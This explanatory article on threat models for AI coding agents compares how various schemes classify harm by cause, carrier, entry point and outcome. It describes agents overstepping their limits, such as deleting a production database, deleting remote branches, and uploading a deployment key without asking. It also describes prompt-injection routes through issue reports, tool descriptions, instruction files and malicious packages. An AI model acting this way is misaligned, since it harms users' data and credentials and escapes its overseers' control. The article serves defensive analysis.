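# Threat models for AI coding agents: classifying the causes and entry routes of harm

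## What a coding agent does and what its threat model must state

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and change files, run commands and use the network to do software work. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples. The same tools also let an agent do damage, such as deleting a database or sending a password to a stranger. This can happen because someone planted instructions in a file the model read, a package contained malicious code, the model made a mistake, or the model was pursuing an aim nobody had given it.

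A threat model states what its authors want to protect, which parts of the system they trust, what could cause harm and which harms count. Writing one for a coding agent requires some knowledge of how the agent works.

### The working loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The *harness*, sometimes called the scaffold, is the software around the model that turns that text into actions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) defines the harness as everything a multi-step agent needs between a person and the company that serves the model: the code that assembles each request, runs the tools, applies permissions, stores the conversation and shows the person what happened.

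Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix some failing tests. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes six steps: the agent runs the test suite, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again. Each step goes through the same loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's product. The harness puts the developer's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a *tool call*, a request to run a command, edit a file or use some other tool. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. So the model first receives the request, then the request plus the list of failing tests, then both of those plus the contents of a source file. The loop continues until the model returns a final message, which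 can take hundreds of passes.

The *context* is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next step. In Codex, it holds tool definitions, general instructions, a description of the sandbox and any standing instructions from the user's files before the developer's request arrives. As the agent works on the bug fix, it adds source code, error messages and perhaps a web page or an issue report. On a public project, almost anyone can file an issue report.

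Much of the text a coding agent reads comes from people the developer has never met. Joshi's *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a design for a harness that resists planted instructions, classifies inputs as trusted or untrusted by their origin. The trusted inputs are the user's request, the system prompt that the developer configured and the user's private settings. File contents, command output and any project configuration that a contributor can edit are untrusted. The model reads both kinds in one transcript, and either may influence its tool calls. Joshi therefore treats a model's reply as "a request, not a decision", which the harness has to check against permissions that the conversation cannot change.

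Code execution is a second entry route, and it is easier to overlook. When the harness runs the test suite, the machine executes whatever code the tests contain or load, including code that never entered the context. An attacker who controls that code does not need to manipulate the model.

### What the agent can reach, and on whose authority

Anthropic describes Claude Code's access to the terminal as "any command you could run", which includes build tools, package managers and version control. The agent runs with the permissions of the person who started it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* makes the same observation about coding agents generally, and lists what they can often reach on a developer's machine: API keys in environment variables, cloud credentials, access tokens in project files, SSH keys for other servers,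 and proprietary source code. Many of these are unrelated to the agent's task. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) contrasts this with Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle that every program should run with the least privilege its job requires. A newly installed coding agent usually has all the file, credential and network access its user has.

Harnesses can limit this access. Claude Code's manual mode asks the user before file edits and shell commands. In its auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky, so safety depends partly on the classifier's *miss rate*, the share of harmful actions that a safeguard lets through. A sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces, limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, but it may not cover every tool. Bolin reported in January 2026 that the Codex sandbox applied only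 to the shell tool that Codex provided, and that tools from other suppliers had to enforce their own limits.

Other suppliers are everywhere in software work:

- A *package* is a bundle of reusable code that developers download from a public registry. A package that a project needs is one of its *dependencies*, and it usually has dependencies of its own. Installing it or running the project's tests can execute its code with the agent's permissions.
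- An *instruction file*, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, sits in a project or on a machine, and agents read it as standing guidance. In a shared project, whoever can change the file can change the guidance.
- A *skill* is a set of instructions that the harness loads for a particular kind of job.
- An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface. It supplies both the tools and the descriptions by which the model chooses among them.
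- A *hook* is a command that the harness runs automatically when some event occurs, such as the end of an update.

These categories are not always clear-cut. Apache Magpie (2026), the published threat model of a framework of skills for open-source maintainers, defines a skill as a prompt and explicitly not code, but NVIDIA points out that skills can include scripts that run as soon as the agent calls the skill. Each description fits some skills, so an analyst has to check what a given skill contains to decide whether it can only influence the model or can also act on the machine directly. Hooks are easier to classify. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) stresses that the harness launches them outside the model's decision path, so a defence that inspects prompts or model behaviour cannot detect them.

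### Four things to state

The classic definition of a threat model comes from RFC 3552, an internet engineering document. *definitions?* (2019), a message to a standards mailing list, still quoted its definition of a threat model as a description of the capabilities that an attacker is assumed to have against some resource. That is too narrow for a coding agent, which can wipe a disk without an attacker being involved. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) lets "adversary" refer more broadly to a danger to users, whether or not a person is behind it. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from NIST, the US standards institute, is similarly broad. It names hostile data at training or run time, models with deliberately placed backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour nonetheless threatens security.

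A usable threat model for a coding agent must state four things. The first is the *assets*, the things worth protecting, which are usually credentials, source code, production data and the machine itself.

The threat model must next state its *trusted parts*, the components whose malicious behavior or failure the analysis leaves aside. It should name each one, because there are often more than people expect. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026), on hiding part of a research program from an agent that must still be able to build it, has to trust the operating system's kernel, the container runtime, the vendor's harness, the model service, the compiler, and any hook or policy server the user adds.

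The statement must also name the *possible causes of harm*. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) covers an unusually broad set. The user makes a benign, possibly ambiguous request, and the agent may make a mistake, go beyond what the user intended, or follow untrusted content. Scripts in the project may also do more than their names suggest.

Finally, a threat model must state the *outcomes that count* as harm. NVIDIA leaves out inaccurate or manipulated output and treats it as the user's responsibility. The threat model in *SkillShield* (2026), by contrast, includes malicious code generation as well as harmful tool use. If an agent writes a login page with a vulnerability, NVIDIA's analysis does not count it as a security event, while *SkillShield*'s may count it as a successful attack. The question in W3C's guide about who may use or be affected by a system is useful here because the people affected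 may never have used the agent.

### A worked example: Joos and Pradel

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, November 2026) states all four. A user or an automated pipeline gives the agent a task on a code repository. The agent works in a development environment, which may be the user's own machine, a container or a server that builds and tests code automatically. There it has broad rights to read and write files, execute code and send network requests. It can also read the passwords and keys stored there, which must never reach an untrusted remote address.

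Joos and Pradel trust the user to submit a legitimate task. They also trust the harness, assuming that the user installed it from a trusted vendor, no attacker has modified it and it works as intended. They trust the operating system's kernel, the installed system tools and the model provider, which they assume does not misuse the sensitive data it receives. They place the model between trusted and untrusted because it is not malicious but is prone to misalignment (pursuing aims its developers or users did not intend), hallucination (inventing facts) and manipulation. They treat everything else as untrusted or only partly trusted.

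One of the attacker's four capabilities is *prompt injection*, text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is *indirect* when the text arrives in material the agent reads while working.

| Capability | What the attacker controls | What must happen for harm to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text in the task description or in a tool's output | The model follows the text |
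| Malicious agent tool | A tool whose behaviour differs from its description | The model calls the tool, typically for its advertised purpose |
| Poisoned environment | A script already on the machine | The agent runs it, by accident or on instruction |
| Poisoned repository | Code in the project or in its dependencies | The agent does ordinary work, such as running tests |

The attacker uses these to pursue four kinds of harm: damaging the development environment, stealing or destroying the user's data, taking control of the environment, and misusing it against third parties. The defence must stop the harmful effect before it happens and leave the agent able to finish the legitimate part of its task, but it does not have to stop the attacker from manipulating the model. Clumsy code changes, wasted model requests, and attacks that do not involve the agent are out of scope.

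A trusted user can still submit text that an attacker controls. Joos and Pradel allow for such passages in the task description, as when a developer pastes in an issue report without checking it. A threat model with only the assumption that "user input is trusted" would miss this case.

The capabilities also overlap. If a prompt injection contains an instruction to run a harmless-looking script already on the machine, the first and third rows of the table both apply. An analyst who needs exactly one label per incident will have to add a rule for such cases.

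The threat model doesn't explain how an agent could cause harm by mistake. It lists hallucination among the language model's weaknesses, and the defence is supposed to stop harmful effects whenever the agent deviates from the task. But the stated goal is to prevent *the attacker* from causing harm, and all four capabilities belong to an attacker. The experiment likewise includes one attack route for each capability and no case of an unprompted error. The same defence might well catch an agent that deletes a system file by mistake.

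### What happens when one trust assumption changes

*Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model* recounts that RFC 3552 (2003) assumed the computers at both ends of a connection were uncompromised, while an attacker had nearly complete control of the channel between them. The assumption about endpoints let protocol designers concentrate on the channel for decades. A coding agent's threat model is instead mainly concerned with what happens at one of the endpoints.

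**The user as attacker.** Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, studied coding agents that control a robot arm and separated three sources of risk. A well-meaning user may not realise that a request is dangerous in the present surroundings, and the agent should then spot the danger on the user's behalf. A malicious user may ask for harm outright, and the agent should refuse. Or a third party may plant instructions in something the agent reads while the user and the request are both benign, in which case the best result is presumably to ignore the planted text and finish the job. The harm can be identical in all three cases while the right response differs. (The models they tested did not behave as if it differed. Three GPT-6-series models running in Codex never refused or asked for confirmation in any recorded episode.)

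Adding a malicious user to Joos and Pradel's model would weaken their defence, which uses a second language model to judge whether each operation is safe and whether the user's task requires it. If the attacker sets the task, the fact that the task requires an operation no longer counts in its favour, and only the safety judgment is left. Approval prompts fail more completely, because the attacker answers them. Protection must then come from parties the user does not control. In *SkillShield*, the adversary may write the task but cannot touch the agent's code or system prompt, which belong to the operator, or the model's weights, which belong to the provider. The assets also change, because the potential victims are now mostly people other than the user. Many analysts leave this case out. NIST's request excludes the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, and Apache Magpie excludes a malicious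 operator. Those limits are reasonable, but they mean that neither document can serve as evidence about hostile users.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built at Amazon that trusts the human who grants the agent its rights, a small base of code and the provider's interface. It treats the model as untrusted, along with every tool result, repository, AGENTS.md file and plugin. The analysis assumes that an attacker's text has already taken over the model's choices, the point where most other analyses end, and examines what the model can then do. The design aims to limit the model to what the human's grant permits. An instruction file may cause the model to attempt a forbidden upload, but no text can widen the grant.

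GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that run unattended on its servers. GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it should not, keeps authentication secrets out of the agent's container, holds the agent's changes until they pass automatic checks, and logs activity at each trust boundary. GitHub's accompanying *Security Architecture* assumes that an adversary can make an untrusted component behave in any way its privileges allow.

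Under this approach, the design does not depend on the cause of a bad action. Apache Magpie calls the model a "semi-trusted executor", and according to its documentation, its safeguards treat an injected instruction and an honest mistake identically. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of this simplification. A hijacked model can still do damage within the permissions it has been granted, because a permitted action remains permitted even when the model takes it for a bad reason. For example, an agent that is allowed to read a key and to publish files can publish the key.

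Trust can also be partial. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) assumes that the system can identify a skill's author and hold them accountable, but does not presume that the author is correct or benign, so the skill's description of itself still needs to be tested.

**The provider as attacker.** Eisenach and colleagues distrust the model's choices but trust the provider's interface. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual assumptions. It treats the harness and the user's machine as sound, and the adversary is a provider, an intermediary or a compromised router that may silently substitute a different model for the advertised one. The asset is the accuracy of the model's label. The evidence comes from records of the agent's behaviour on the user's machine, which the adversary cannot alter. Prompt injection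 hardly figures in this analysis, and a filter for it would not prevent the substitution.

The hardest assumption to give up is that a harness from an unknown vendor can be trusted, because the harness assembles the context, applies the permissions, displays the approval requests and usually writes the log. Joos and Pradel also rely on it to pass their second model the task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason. If the harness is untrustworthy, all of that evidence is doubtful, and the remaining safeguards are those beneath or outside the harness, such as a separate machine with restricted network access and no secrets. GitHub's design comes closest to this arrangement, because it runs the coding product in an untrusted container and the firewall and gateways in trusted ones. Most other analyses exclude the case of an untrustworthy harness. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May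 Not* explicitly treats neither the model nor the harness as hostile. Independent checks are also limited. According to *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026), earlier comparisons covered either three coding agents or eleven harnesses with accessible source code, which left closed-source products underrepresented. For those products, trust in the harness seems to rest largely on the vendor's reputation.

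### A more formal model

Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, represent the agent as a triple (L, T, Σ), where L is the language model, T the set of tools and Σ the context. T consists of built-in tools, such as command execution and file access, and external tools, such as those an MCP server adds. Each tool t has a description and named arguments, and calling it returns a result r = t(arguments). The agent appends the description, the arguments and the result to Σ, and the model continues from the updated context.

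In this threat model, the attacker controls one external tool, including its description and results, and has somehow got the user to connect to it. The attacker cannot modify the model or the context, cannot alter or directly invoke the built-in tools, and has no administrator rights. The user's requests are benign. The attacker wants to learn the agent's hidden instructions and execute code on the user's machine.

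In this notation, an attacker who "cannot modify" Σ can still add to it, because the tool's description and results routinely go into it, but cannot edit what is already there. The triple also has no term for the machine. A poisoned dependency that acts while the tests run would show up only through whatever output the test command returned, and a file deletion would not show up at all. Joos and Pradel can represent both because they model the development environment separately.

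The two papers also mean different things by a malicious tool. For Xie and colleagues, it is mainly a source of text that steers the model towards the built-in tools. For Joos and Pradel, the tool's own code may also do the damage while the model does nothing wrong. Two analysts could therefore put these attacks in the same category but disagree about whether better model training would help.

### Cause, carrier, entry point and outcome

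Four terms help avoid that confusion, and the opening example in Joos and Pradel illustrates them all. An attacker offers a tool that checks whether a proposed code change is well formed. The tool performs the check but also silently deletes a system file that holds group passwords.

The *cause* is why the agent took a harmful action. Here it is a *compromised component*, meaning a package, tool, extension or skill whose behaviour an attacker controls. The *carrier* is the object that brings the attacker's influence to the agent, here the checking tool. The *entry point* is where the carrier reaches the agent's context or the machine the agent works on, here the MCP connection through which the user added the tool. The *outcome* is the resulting harm, here the destruction of data.

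The same file could have disappeared for other reasons. Injected instructions in an issue report could have led the model to delete it. The model could have made a plain mistake, including a *hallucinated action*, which is based on something the model invented, such as the file being left over from an earlier test. It could have deleted the file to clear an error that blocked the user's task. This would be *overreach*, an action that serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. The model could also have been *misaligned*, or an attacker could have *tampered* with it through its training data or weights.

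An agent can cause harm by making a mistake, overreaching or pursuing a misaligned aim without any attacker being involved, so there may be no poisoned file or malicious package for an investigator to find. Finding neither is weak evidence that there was no attacker until the investigator has checked both the agent's context and the code that ran beneath the tool calls.

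## Choosing what to classify by: cause, entry point or outcome

Several published schemes classify what goes wrong with agents, and they differ mostly in what they sort by. Some sort by cause, some sort attacks by the route they take or by how the attacker words them, and others sort by the resulting harm. An invented event makes the differences easier to see.

A developer asks a coding agent to find out why a new release fails to deploy. While the agent works, the project's deployment key, the credential that lets software publish to the live servers, leaves the developer's machine for a server outside the company. At first the developer has only a network log that shows the transfer. At least six histories fit it:

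- *Planted text.* An issue report that the agent read contained instructions to upload the key.
- *Malicious package.* The agent ran the test suite, and a package that the tests load sent the key. The model never requested the upload.
- *Mistake.* The model took the outside server for the company's own test server.
- *Overreach.* The model knew that the server belonged to an outside debugging service. It uploaded the project's settings, key included, to find the fault faster, and did not ask first.
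- *Misaligned model.* The model sent the key in pursuit of an aim of its own.
- *Tampered model.* An attacker had altered the model during training so that it would send keys out.

### Sorting by cause

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. In *overeager behaviour*, the agent overreaches, for example by using a credential it happened to find. In an *honest mistake*, it misjudges how far the effects of an action will spread, for example by assuming a shared resource is only for testing. The other two reasons are *prompt injection* and a *misaligned model*. Anthropic said it did not currently see misalignment in practice, though it tests for misalignment in every model it releases.

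The planted text, the mistake, the overreach and the misaligned model each have an obvious place in this list. The malicious package has no place in it, because Anthropic lists reasons for the agent's dangerous action, and running the tests was sensible. The closest label for the tampered model is "misaligned model", but it fits badly because the goal came from an attacker.

The line between overreach and mistake is hard to draw even in Anthropic's examples. Its internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction. Anthropic attributes this to overeagerness, but a misinterpreted instruction sounds at least as much like an honest mistake. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. This was a mistake if the model believed it had found the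 right job and overreach if it knew it was guessing, but the command would be the same in both cases.

NIST's January 2026 request for information has three classes: adversarial attacks, planted backdoors and harmful behaviour by uncompromised models. The classes depend mainly on whether someone has interfered with the model. Adversarial attacks include both indirect prompt injection and training data poisoning. For uncompromised models, NIST's examples are misaligned objectives and specification gaming (meeting an objective as written while defeating its purpose).

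In the invented event, the planted text is an adversarial attack. The mistake, the overreach and the misaligned model fall into the uncompromised-model class, although NIST's examples suggest that its staff were thinking more of misalignment than of ordinary error. The tampered model can fit two classes, since an attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data.

NIST sets aside risks that agents share with other software and concentrates on those that come from having a machine-learning model inside. The malicious package again seems to fall outside this scope, because it would also steal keys from a human who ran the same tests. The scope suits a request about what is new, but an analyst who copied it into the threat model of a coding agent would leave out one of the more ordinary ways to lose a key. The replies to NIST give some support for not copying it. *Summary Analysis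 of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring novel threats, and equally wide agreement that basic cybersecurity practice remains relevant but needs adapting.

Anyone comparing documents should also check how each one uses "misaligned". Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes attacks by malicious actors from accidental harm to users. But it uses "misaligned agent actions" for actions outside the agent's intended scope that result from prompt injection, bad instructions or errors that build up over many steps, so an incident with that label might have any cause in Anthropic's list.

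### Sorting attacks by route and construction

Other schemes cover attacks only, and in more detail. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, reviewed 78 studies and describe each attack along three dimensions:

- The *delivery vector* is the way the attack arrives. It may be direct, through the user's own input; indirect, through a repository, documentation or a web page; or at the level of the protocol that connects agents to tools.
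- The *modality* is the form of the attack, which may be ordinary text, meaning implied by code or context, or a medium such as images and audio.
- The *propagation behaviour* is what happens afterwards. The attack may end after one interaction, establish itself for later sessions or spread to other projects and agents.

They list the attacker's objectives separately: stealing data, inserting bad code, gaining privileges, disrupting work and establishing persistent access.

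In this scheme, the planted-text version of the event is an indirect, text-based, single-interaction attack that arrives through a repository, with data theft as its objective. The other five histories do not fit the scheme, because it classifies only prompt injections.

Maloyan and Namiot state that one attack can fall into several of their categories, and they intend the scheme for describing the components of an attack. Their example of overlap is a tool with a malicious description, which arrives through the protocol and typically works through meaning, two categories from different dimensions. Categories within a dimension can also overlap. Maloyan and Namiot define indirect injection as malicious instructions in external content. A tool description from an outside supplier is external content, so the poisoned tool fits two delivery vectors. Persistence also appears twice, as a propagation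 behaviour and as an objective.

In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) complains that analysts can describe a classic software exploit part by part, but usually document an injection by copying out its text. McHugh's August 2026 model has seven components. Five belong to the injected material: the carrier (the benign-looking content around the instruction), the concealment, the context-break (text that makes the trusted task seem finished), the privilege escalation (whatever makes the model willing or able to act) and the payload (the instruction itself). The other two describe the surroundings: the delivery vector, which is direct or indirect, and the return channel, through which results reach the attacker.

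For the leaked key, the issue report is the carrier, the delivery is indirect, the payload is a request for a secret and the return channel is the upload. McHugh calls this kind of privilege escalation capability abuse, because the agent already had permission to read the key and use the network. The concealment and context-break fields may stay empty. McHugh records persistence separately from delivery, so if an attacker alters an instruction file, the classification can show both that the text arrived indirectly and that it persists. Persistence can still appear twice, though, as in Maloyan and Namiot's scheme, because it is also a possible aim of the payload.

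McHugh uses "carrier" more narrowly than its general sense of an object that brings an attacker's influence to the agent. A malicious package that steals the key by running its own code is a carrier in the general sense, but McHugh's record does not apply to it because the package contains no injected text.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, narrow the subject further. PIAtlas, their October 2026 scheme, classifies only the construction of the injected text, meaning how the attacker builds it to make the model comply. They hold the attacker's request fixed and work out which other parts of the text the attacker could change. Their simplified account of how a model handles an instruction has six decisions, each of which depends on a different part of the text, and each part gives a class:

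| Class | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself |
| Structural spoofing | Its apparent source |
| Obfuscation | How easily a reader or filter can read it |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply |
| Scenario framing | The role or situation in which the model judges the request |
| Output coercion | The form of the response |

They deliberately exclude the delivery channel, the attacker's goal and how the attacker found the wording. If the issue report simply contained an instruction to upload the key, its only label would be instruction manipulation. The same sentence on a web page would get the same label, and so would a plain command to delete a database. The label is therefore almost no help to the developer with the leaked key in working out where to look or what to repair.

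PIAtlas is more useful to someone testing a defence, who needs to know how varied the test attacks were. Damianakis and Psounis found that commonly used agent benchmarks cover only two to four of the six classes. They also mapped thirteen disclosed incidents and acknowledge that in many of them the decisive trick was how the attack was delivered, which their scheme leaves out.

### Sorting by harm

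*WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) is a test environment in which agents belonging to different people have to complete a task together. One of its six domains is software engineering, with separate agents for the person writing the change, the reviewer, the code's owner and the owner of the automated tests. Each of the 124 tasks has five versions, one without an attacker and four with an attack aimed at a different family of harm. *Collaboration* harm disrupts the shared task, *security* harm compromises tools or evidence, *privacy* harm moves protected information to someone with no right to it, and *governance* harm relies on an invalid approval or the wrong person's authority.

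For every attack, the designers recorded the delivery surface and the harm surface in separate fields. A message from another participant and an altered database row can lead to the same harm, and one kind of delivery can lead to several harms. Analysts who use one list for both surfaces lose this information.

The leaked key would be a privacy harm under these definitions, which may surprise engineers who think of a stolen credential as a typical security failure. It could also be a governance harm if sending the key needed an approval that nobody gave. Wang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in their tests by deciding in advance which harm each attack targets, but someone investigating a real incident has no such label.

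They count an attack as successful only if a language model acting as judge finds both the intended final harm and clear evidence linking it to the attack. The attacker's material also must not create the harmful state by itself. An agent has to accept it, pass it on or act on it. The evidence rule keeps coincidental mistakes from inflating the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their harmful outcome. But it also excludes the versions of the leaked key caused by mistake, overreach or misalignment, even though the key is just as exposed.

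Anthropic also sorts by harm when deciding which actions to block. Its four reasons explain the threat model, but its auto-mode classifier uses more than twenty default rules in four groups: destroying or exfiltrating data, weakening security, crossing trust boundaries, and bypassing review or affecting other people. Sending the key outside matches the exfiltration group and probably also the trust-boundary group, which includes sending data to a service the user never specified. The overlap matters little here, since either match is a reason to block the upload.

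### OWASP's mixed list

OWASP, a community organisation best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, released a Top 10 for agents in December 2025. OWASP (2025) describes it as a framework for identifying the most critical risks and a starting point for reducing them. OWASP has a separate list for language-model applications and announced a new edition of it in September (OWASP, 2026).

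The ten entries include causes, design weaknesses and outcomes. Three are causes: agent goal hijack (an attacker steers the agent towards other objectives), supply-chain vulnerabilities, and the poisoning of memory and context. Identity and privilege abuse and insecure communication between agents are mainly design weaknesses that an attacker or an error may expose. Unexpected code execution and cascading failures are closer to outcomes. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates a cascade with a monitoring agent that raises a false alarm, which could originate from either a hallucination or an injected alert. The cascading failures entry covers both cases. The remaining entries are tool misuse, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

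Most versions of the leaked-key case could therefore have more than one label. The planted text is both a goal hijack and tool misuse, since the agent used a legitimate tool to upload the key. The malicious package is a supply-chain vulnerability and perhaps unexpected code execution. Whether the mistake counts as tool misuse depends on whose description the analyst follows. Sotiropoulos mostly describes attackers who influence the agent's choice of tool, while Snyk's *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation* includes ambiguous instructions and flawed planning, which need no attacker.

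"Rogue agents" is the broadest entry. It covers both agents that become misaligned and agents that an attacker has compromised, so an investigator who reads only the label cannot tell which occurred. Sotiropoulos's example is an agent that invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database.

Analysts can also give one incident different labels without disagreeing about the facts. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists an exploit of GitHub's MCP server as a supply-chain vulnerability. Maloyan and Namiot describe what appears to be the same exploit, but attribute it to malicious text in a GitHub issue, which the agent reads through that server. On their account, the server was genuine. The supply-chain label directs attention to vetting the tool, although the harmful text came from an outsider's issue report.

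The OWASP list is still a reasonable checklist, since a team that reviews all ten entries will probably consider most of the ways the key could leak. But it's a poor basis for statistics, because the number of incidents under each entry depends on which of several correct labels the analyst chose.

| Scheme | Separates | Merges | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four reasons | Overreach, mistake, injection, misalignment | Tampered and misaligned models, if tampering counts | Harm by a package's own code; hostile users |
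| NIST's three classes | Attacks, backdoors, behaviour of uncompromised models | Mistake, overreach and misalignment; injection and data poisoning | Flaws shared with ordinary software |
| Maloyan and Namiot | Delivery, modality, propagation, objective | Poisoned tool descriptions with other protocol attacks | Everything without an attacker |
| McHugh's components | Parts of one injection; delivery from persistence | Different wordings with the same aim | Everything except injection |
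| Damianakis and Psounis's PIAtlas | Six ways to build the injected text | All delivery channels; all attacker goals | Everything except injected text |
| *WeClawArena* (Wang and colleagues) | Delivery from harm; four families of harm | Causes of harm in runs without an attacker | Those same runs, from the attack success rate |
| OWASP's agentic list | Ten prominent risks | Misaligned, compromised and mistaken agents, under "rogue agents" | A consistent basis for sorting |

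### Why carriers and entry points do not fit every cause

Four of the seven schemes can fully describe the leaked key only if an attacker was involved. Carrier and entry point have the same limitation, because both describe how an attacker's influence reached the agent. In the mistake, overreach and misaligned-model cases, the harmful choice arose in the model instead.

The term "carrier" is too broad if it covers any text an agent read before a bad decision, such as the list of jobs read by the agent that cancelled the wrong one. An agent reads something before nearly everything it does, so every incident would have dozens of carriers and the field would no longer help anyone find an attacker.

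Outdated documentation is harder to classify. Suppose the model sends the key to a server listed in a project's setup guide, but the company has since given up that server. Text in the context led to the harm, as an injected instruction would have, but nobody planted it; a colleague forgot to update the page. The cause is therefore a mistake with a misleading input. Finding a sentence that the model followed isn't enough to establish injection, because investigators also need evidence of who wrote it and why.

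Unlike the misaligned model, the tampered model has a carrier and something like an entry point, because an attacker's influence reached it through poisoned training data or altered weights. But both came before the session, perhaps by months, so a search of the agent's context and the code that ran that day would find neither.

Even a single carrier may have two entry points. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, a compromised tool is both a malicious-code threat and a source of prompt injection, because its code can run on the machine while its output enters the model's context. An analyst who has to classify such a tool under one entry point may leave the other undefended.

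Outcome is the field that every version of the event shares. It's also usually the first one that the developer can fill in.

### Tests of a good scheme

**Coverage.** A scheme should have a place for every harm within its stated scope. Damianakis and Psounis treat coverage as a hypothesis that a single counterexample could refute, and they searched for one in the 1,488 categories of 44 earlier schemes. They matched 779 categories to at least one of their six classes and judged that the other 709 concerned something else, such as delivery or goals. They found none that required a seventh class. This is useful evidence, but the test was fairly lenient because the same two researchers proposed the classes and decided which categories to set aside.

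A scheme can cover every case if it has a broad enough catch-all class, and NIST's class for uncompromised models comes close to being one. Coverage is less useful when a case shares its label with several unrelated ones.

Analysts who want to count incidents need categories that do not overlap, or their totals will be misleading. PIAtlas shows that exclusive definitions do not guarantee this. It defines six classes that each work through a different part of the text, but it labels pieces of text, and one attack usually contains several pieces. In 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks, the shares of the six classes add up to about 190 per cent. Instruction manipulation appears in 99 per cent of the templates, so that label does little to distinguish one attack from another.

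Maloyan and Namiot intend their scheme as a description, so overlap between its categories is harmless. Overlap becomes a problem when someone uses a descriptive scheme to make a bar chart, because the same case can be counted in more than one bar.

An analyst should be able to assign a label from existing records. PIAtlas does well here because an annotator can check each class against the text without guessing what the attacker intended. A language model did most of the labelling, and on a sample of 300 records its labels agreed with the first author's at 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for the finer techniques, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The first author helped design the scheme, so these figures mainly show that a model can apply the designers' rules, and are weaker evidence that two independent analysts would agree. McHugh also supplies labelling rules, but expects analysts to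 differ over where one of an attacker's objectives ends and the next begins.

Causes are much harder to establish. Anthropic's distinction between an honest mistake and overeager behaviour depends on the model's assumptions about the facts and about what the user had allowed, and a list of commands shows neither. Anthropic withholds tool results and the agent's explanations from its own classifier, partly so that neither can lead it to a bad decision. It accepts that when the agent names a job the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. The classifier can still block the action, but its records would be poor evidence of the cause.

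**Usefulness for choosing a defence.** Damianakis and Psounis admit a new class only if, among other conditions, a distinct kind of defence targets it. This is a good test for any scheme. NIST's class of adversarial attacks does poorly on it, because the class covers both poisoned training data and injected instructions in an issue report that the agent reads later, and checking the training data does nothing about the issue report. Anthropic's separation of injection from the other causes does better. Anthropic scans incoming tool results for signs of injection and warns the model when it finds them, but this scan doesn't help when the model mistakes one server for another.

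How useful a label is also depends on who will act on it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends fitting security guidance to each party and the layers it controls. A model developer that learns obfuscated text often succeeds can, for instance, train on more of it. The company whose key leaked probably can't retrain the model, so it will learn more from a label for the route (the issue tracker) or the weakness (unrestricted network access).

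No single list passes all four tests for the leaked key, so it makes sense to keep cause, carrier, entry point and outcome in separate fields. Each field needs both "none", for when the investigator has looked and found, for example, that a mistake had no carrier, and "unknown", for when nobody has established the answer yet. On the first morning, with only the network log, the developer can enter a leaked credential under outcome and "unknown" everywhere else, which is already enough to justify revoking the key.

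## Identifying prompt injection in the material an agent reads

In one version of the leaked deployment key case, the agent followed an instruction in an issue report to upload the key. A developer who suspects this needs to know how the agent could come to follow a stranger's instruction, where else such an instruction could have appeared, and what evidence would distinguish an injection from a mistake.

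### Why a model follows planted text

A language model's input has no built-in separation between the developer's instructions and other text, such as an issue report. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, traces this problem to the architecture of current agents, which generally have to combine trusted instructions and task data in a single input. A harness can label a passage as a web page, and developers can train a model to give such passages less weight. But the label is only more text in the same input, and the training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in those passages without ruling it out.

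*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Perplexity's reply to NIST's request for information, treats prompt injection as the latest case of an old difficulty in keeping code and data apart. In an agent, plain text functions partly as code because it steers the tool calls. Some of that text is produced only during the session, so nobody can review all of it in advance.

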